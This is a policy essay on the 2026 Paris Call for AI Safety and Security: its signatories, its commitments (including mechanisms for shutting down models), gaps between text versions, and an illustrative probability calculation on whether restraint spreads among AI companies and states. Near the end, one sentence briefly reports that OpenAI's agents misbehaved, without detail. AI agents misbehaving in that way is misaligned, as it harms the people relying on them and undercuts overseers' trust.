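The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, is a rare case of companies and governments making promises in the same document. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed that day (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration remained open to others, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

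Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions.

The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, but did not say what would make them use these mechanisms. The ability to shut models down is still useful, because a government that wants to enforce a pause needs companies that can carry one out.

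The governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognized the need for clear laws on who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Companies and governments together committed to developing a common way of evaluating frontier models and publishing the non-sensitive findings. They also saw value in sharing timely information about serious incidents. If countries hold back because they see a shared danger, sharing this information may be the most useful part of the declaration, since one country could learn from another's accident. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

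In Paris, the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognize. This goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. Mistral's government signed the declaration, but the United States, the most obvious national authority for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, did not. These American companies accepted a principle that their own government had not endorsed, and it will have little effect on them unless Washington sets the standards.

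The signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The published texts also differ slightly, since the signatories call for urgent results in "verification" in the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the word is missing from that passage in the Canadian text.

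The declaration credits the Seoul commitments, among other efforts, with laying the groundwork for cooperation. Company practice has therefore influenced what governments sign, much as it influenced Californian law. The number of signatory governments also rose from six to nine in about a day, but signing required little of them, and most of the new signatories have few frontier developers to restrain. The Paris Call is better evidence that states will join others in signing a document than that they will join them in restraint.

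### An illustrative calculation

The rough calculation below uses invented probabilities to illustrate how much the company record should change someone's mind. The event to predict is that one state slows its own frontier AI development without a treaty and a rival state adopts a comparable limit within a year.

Suppose the starting estimate is 20 percent. The rival joined in two of the four Cold War cases, but 50 percent would be too high because the rival had other strong reasons to act in both, and because historians are more likely to remember examples that somebody followed. For simplicity, suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that companies really influence one another, meaning that one company's costly restraint leads rivals to match it.

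Each piece of evidence changes the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with real influence / chance of the evidence without it)

Rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but this was likely whether or not Anthropic influenced them, because governments were asking for frameworks and companies could write weak ones. If the chance of this was 95 percent with real influence and 80 percent without it, the odds of real influence rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.95/0.80, or about 0.30. The spread of frameworks therefore raises the probability only slightly, from 20 percent to 23 percent.

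OpenAI also introduced costly safeguards, restricted releases and outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did. This would have been less likely without real influence, but still quite possible, because the two companies were finding similar dangers. If the chance of it happening was 60 percent with influence and 30 percent without, the odds of influence double to about 0.59, a probability of 37 percent.

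The 37 percent estimate is for companies. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that states resemble companies in this respect, and that if they don't, the estimate for states stays at 20 percent. The estimate for states is then 0.3 × 37 + 0.7 × 20, or about 25 percent, which is five percentage points higher than it was before taking into account three years of company behaviour.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

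| Assumption | Value used | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 20% | 5% | 7% | 50% | 56% |
| Chance that frameworks spread without real influence | 80% | 95% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of costly matching without real influence | 30% | 60% | 21% | 10% | 33% |
| Chance that states resemble companies | 30% | 10% | 22% | 80% | 34% |

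A person's final estimate about rival states depends far more on their starting estimate than on anything else. The evidence from companies raises an estimate of 5 percent to 7 percent, and one of 50 percent to 56 percent, so two people who disagree about rival states will still disagree after studying it. They would do better to argue about the history of arms control or what the Chinese government wants.

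The chance that states resemble companies limits how much evidence about companies can change the estimate for states. Proving that real influence operates among companies would raise the estimate only to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20, or 44 percent, and disproving it would lower the estimate to 14 percent.

OpenAI's safeguards, restricted releases and evaluators all involved the same two companies, with similar models and similar dangers, so if one case was a coincidence of timing, the others probably were too. Counting them as three separate pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, would therefore make the answer too high, at 35 percent.

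The calculation may also be too generous, because it treats matching a safeguard as evidence about matching a slowdown, which is much more demanding and which no company has clearly done. Someone who thinks only slowdowns count should probably leave out the doubling, and would end up at about 21 percent, almost where they started.

### The case for and against using the company record

The companies are worth studying because they would have to carry out any limit that governments agreed on. Cold War governments mostly controlled their own weapons, but an AI treaty would probably apply to companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Their record shows negotiators how long a company takes to build a safeguard, which promises it later rewrites, and which measurements it could game. Negotiators can learn from the Seoul commitments not to let each party set its own thresholds.

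The evidence about companies is also unusually good. Within hours of Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, Holden Karnofsky explained at length why it had done so, and critics could question him. The Soviet documents on biological weapons are still secret more than fifty years later, and Zilinskas had to rely largely on former scientists who were not cleared to know how their leaders had made the decision.

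The company record arguably understates what states could do. Companies had no enforceable agreement and little to offer each other, and they risked a lawsuit if they coordinated. If some restraint spread under those conditions, governments with treaties and trade to offer might achieve more. This is a reasonable argument for trying to negotiate, but a much weaker one for going first and expecting a rival to follow, because companies had advantages over states that help restraint spread without an agreement, such as shared recruits and a shared government.

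The main argument against using the record to forecast how states will behave is that it doesn't include the most relevant event, a company with a clear lead stopping training for a long time while its rivals decide what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI also did most of the matching that required sacrifice, and they resemble each other more than the United States resembles China.

Companies also find it harder than states to hide what they are doing. Their employees resign and talk to journalists, their customers notice when a model refuses a request, and their investors can sue if they lie in a prospectus. Outsiders learned within months that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved. The Soviet Union concealed much of its biological weapons programme for about two decades, although tens of thousands of people worked on it. A government that expected a rival state to be as easy to observe as an AI company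 could keep believing that the rival had matched its restraint long after the rival had started to cheat.
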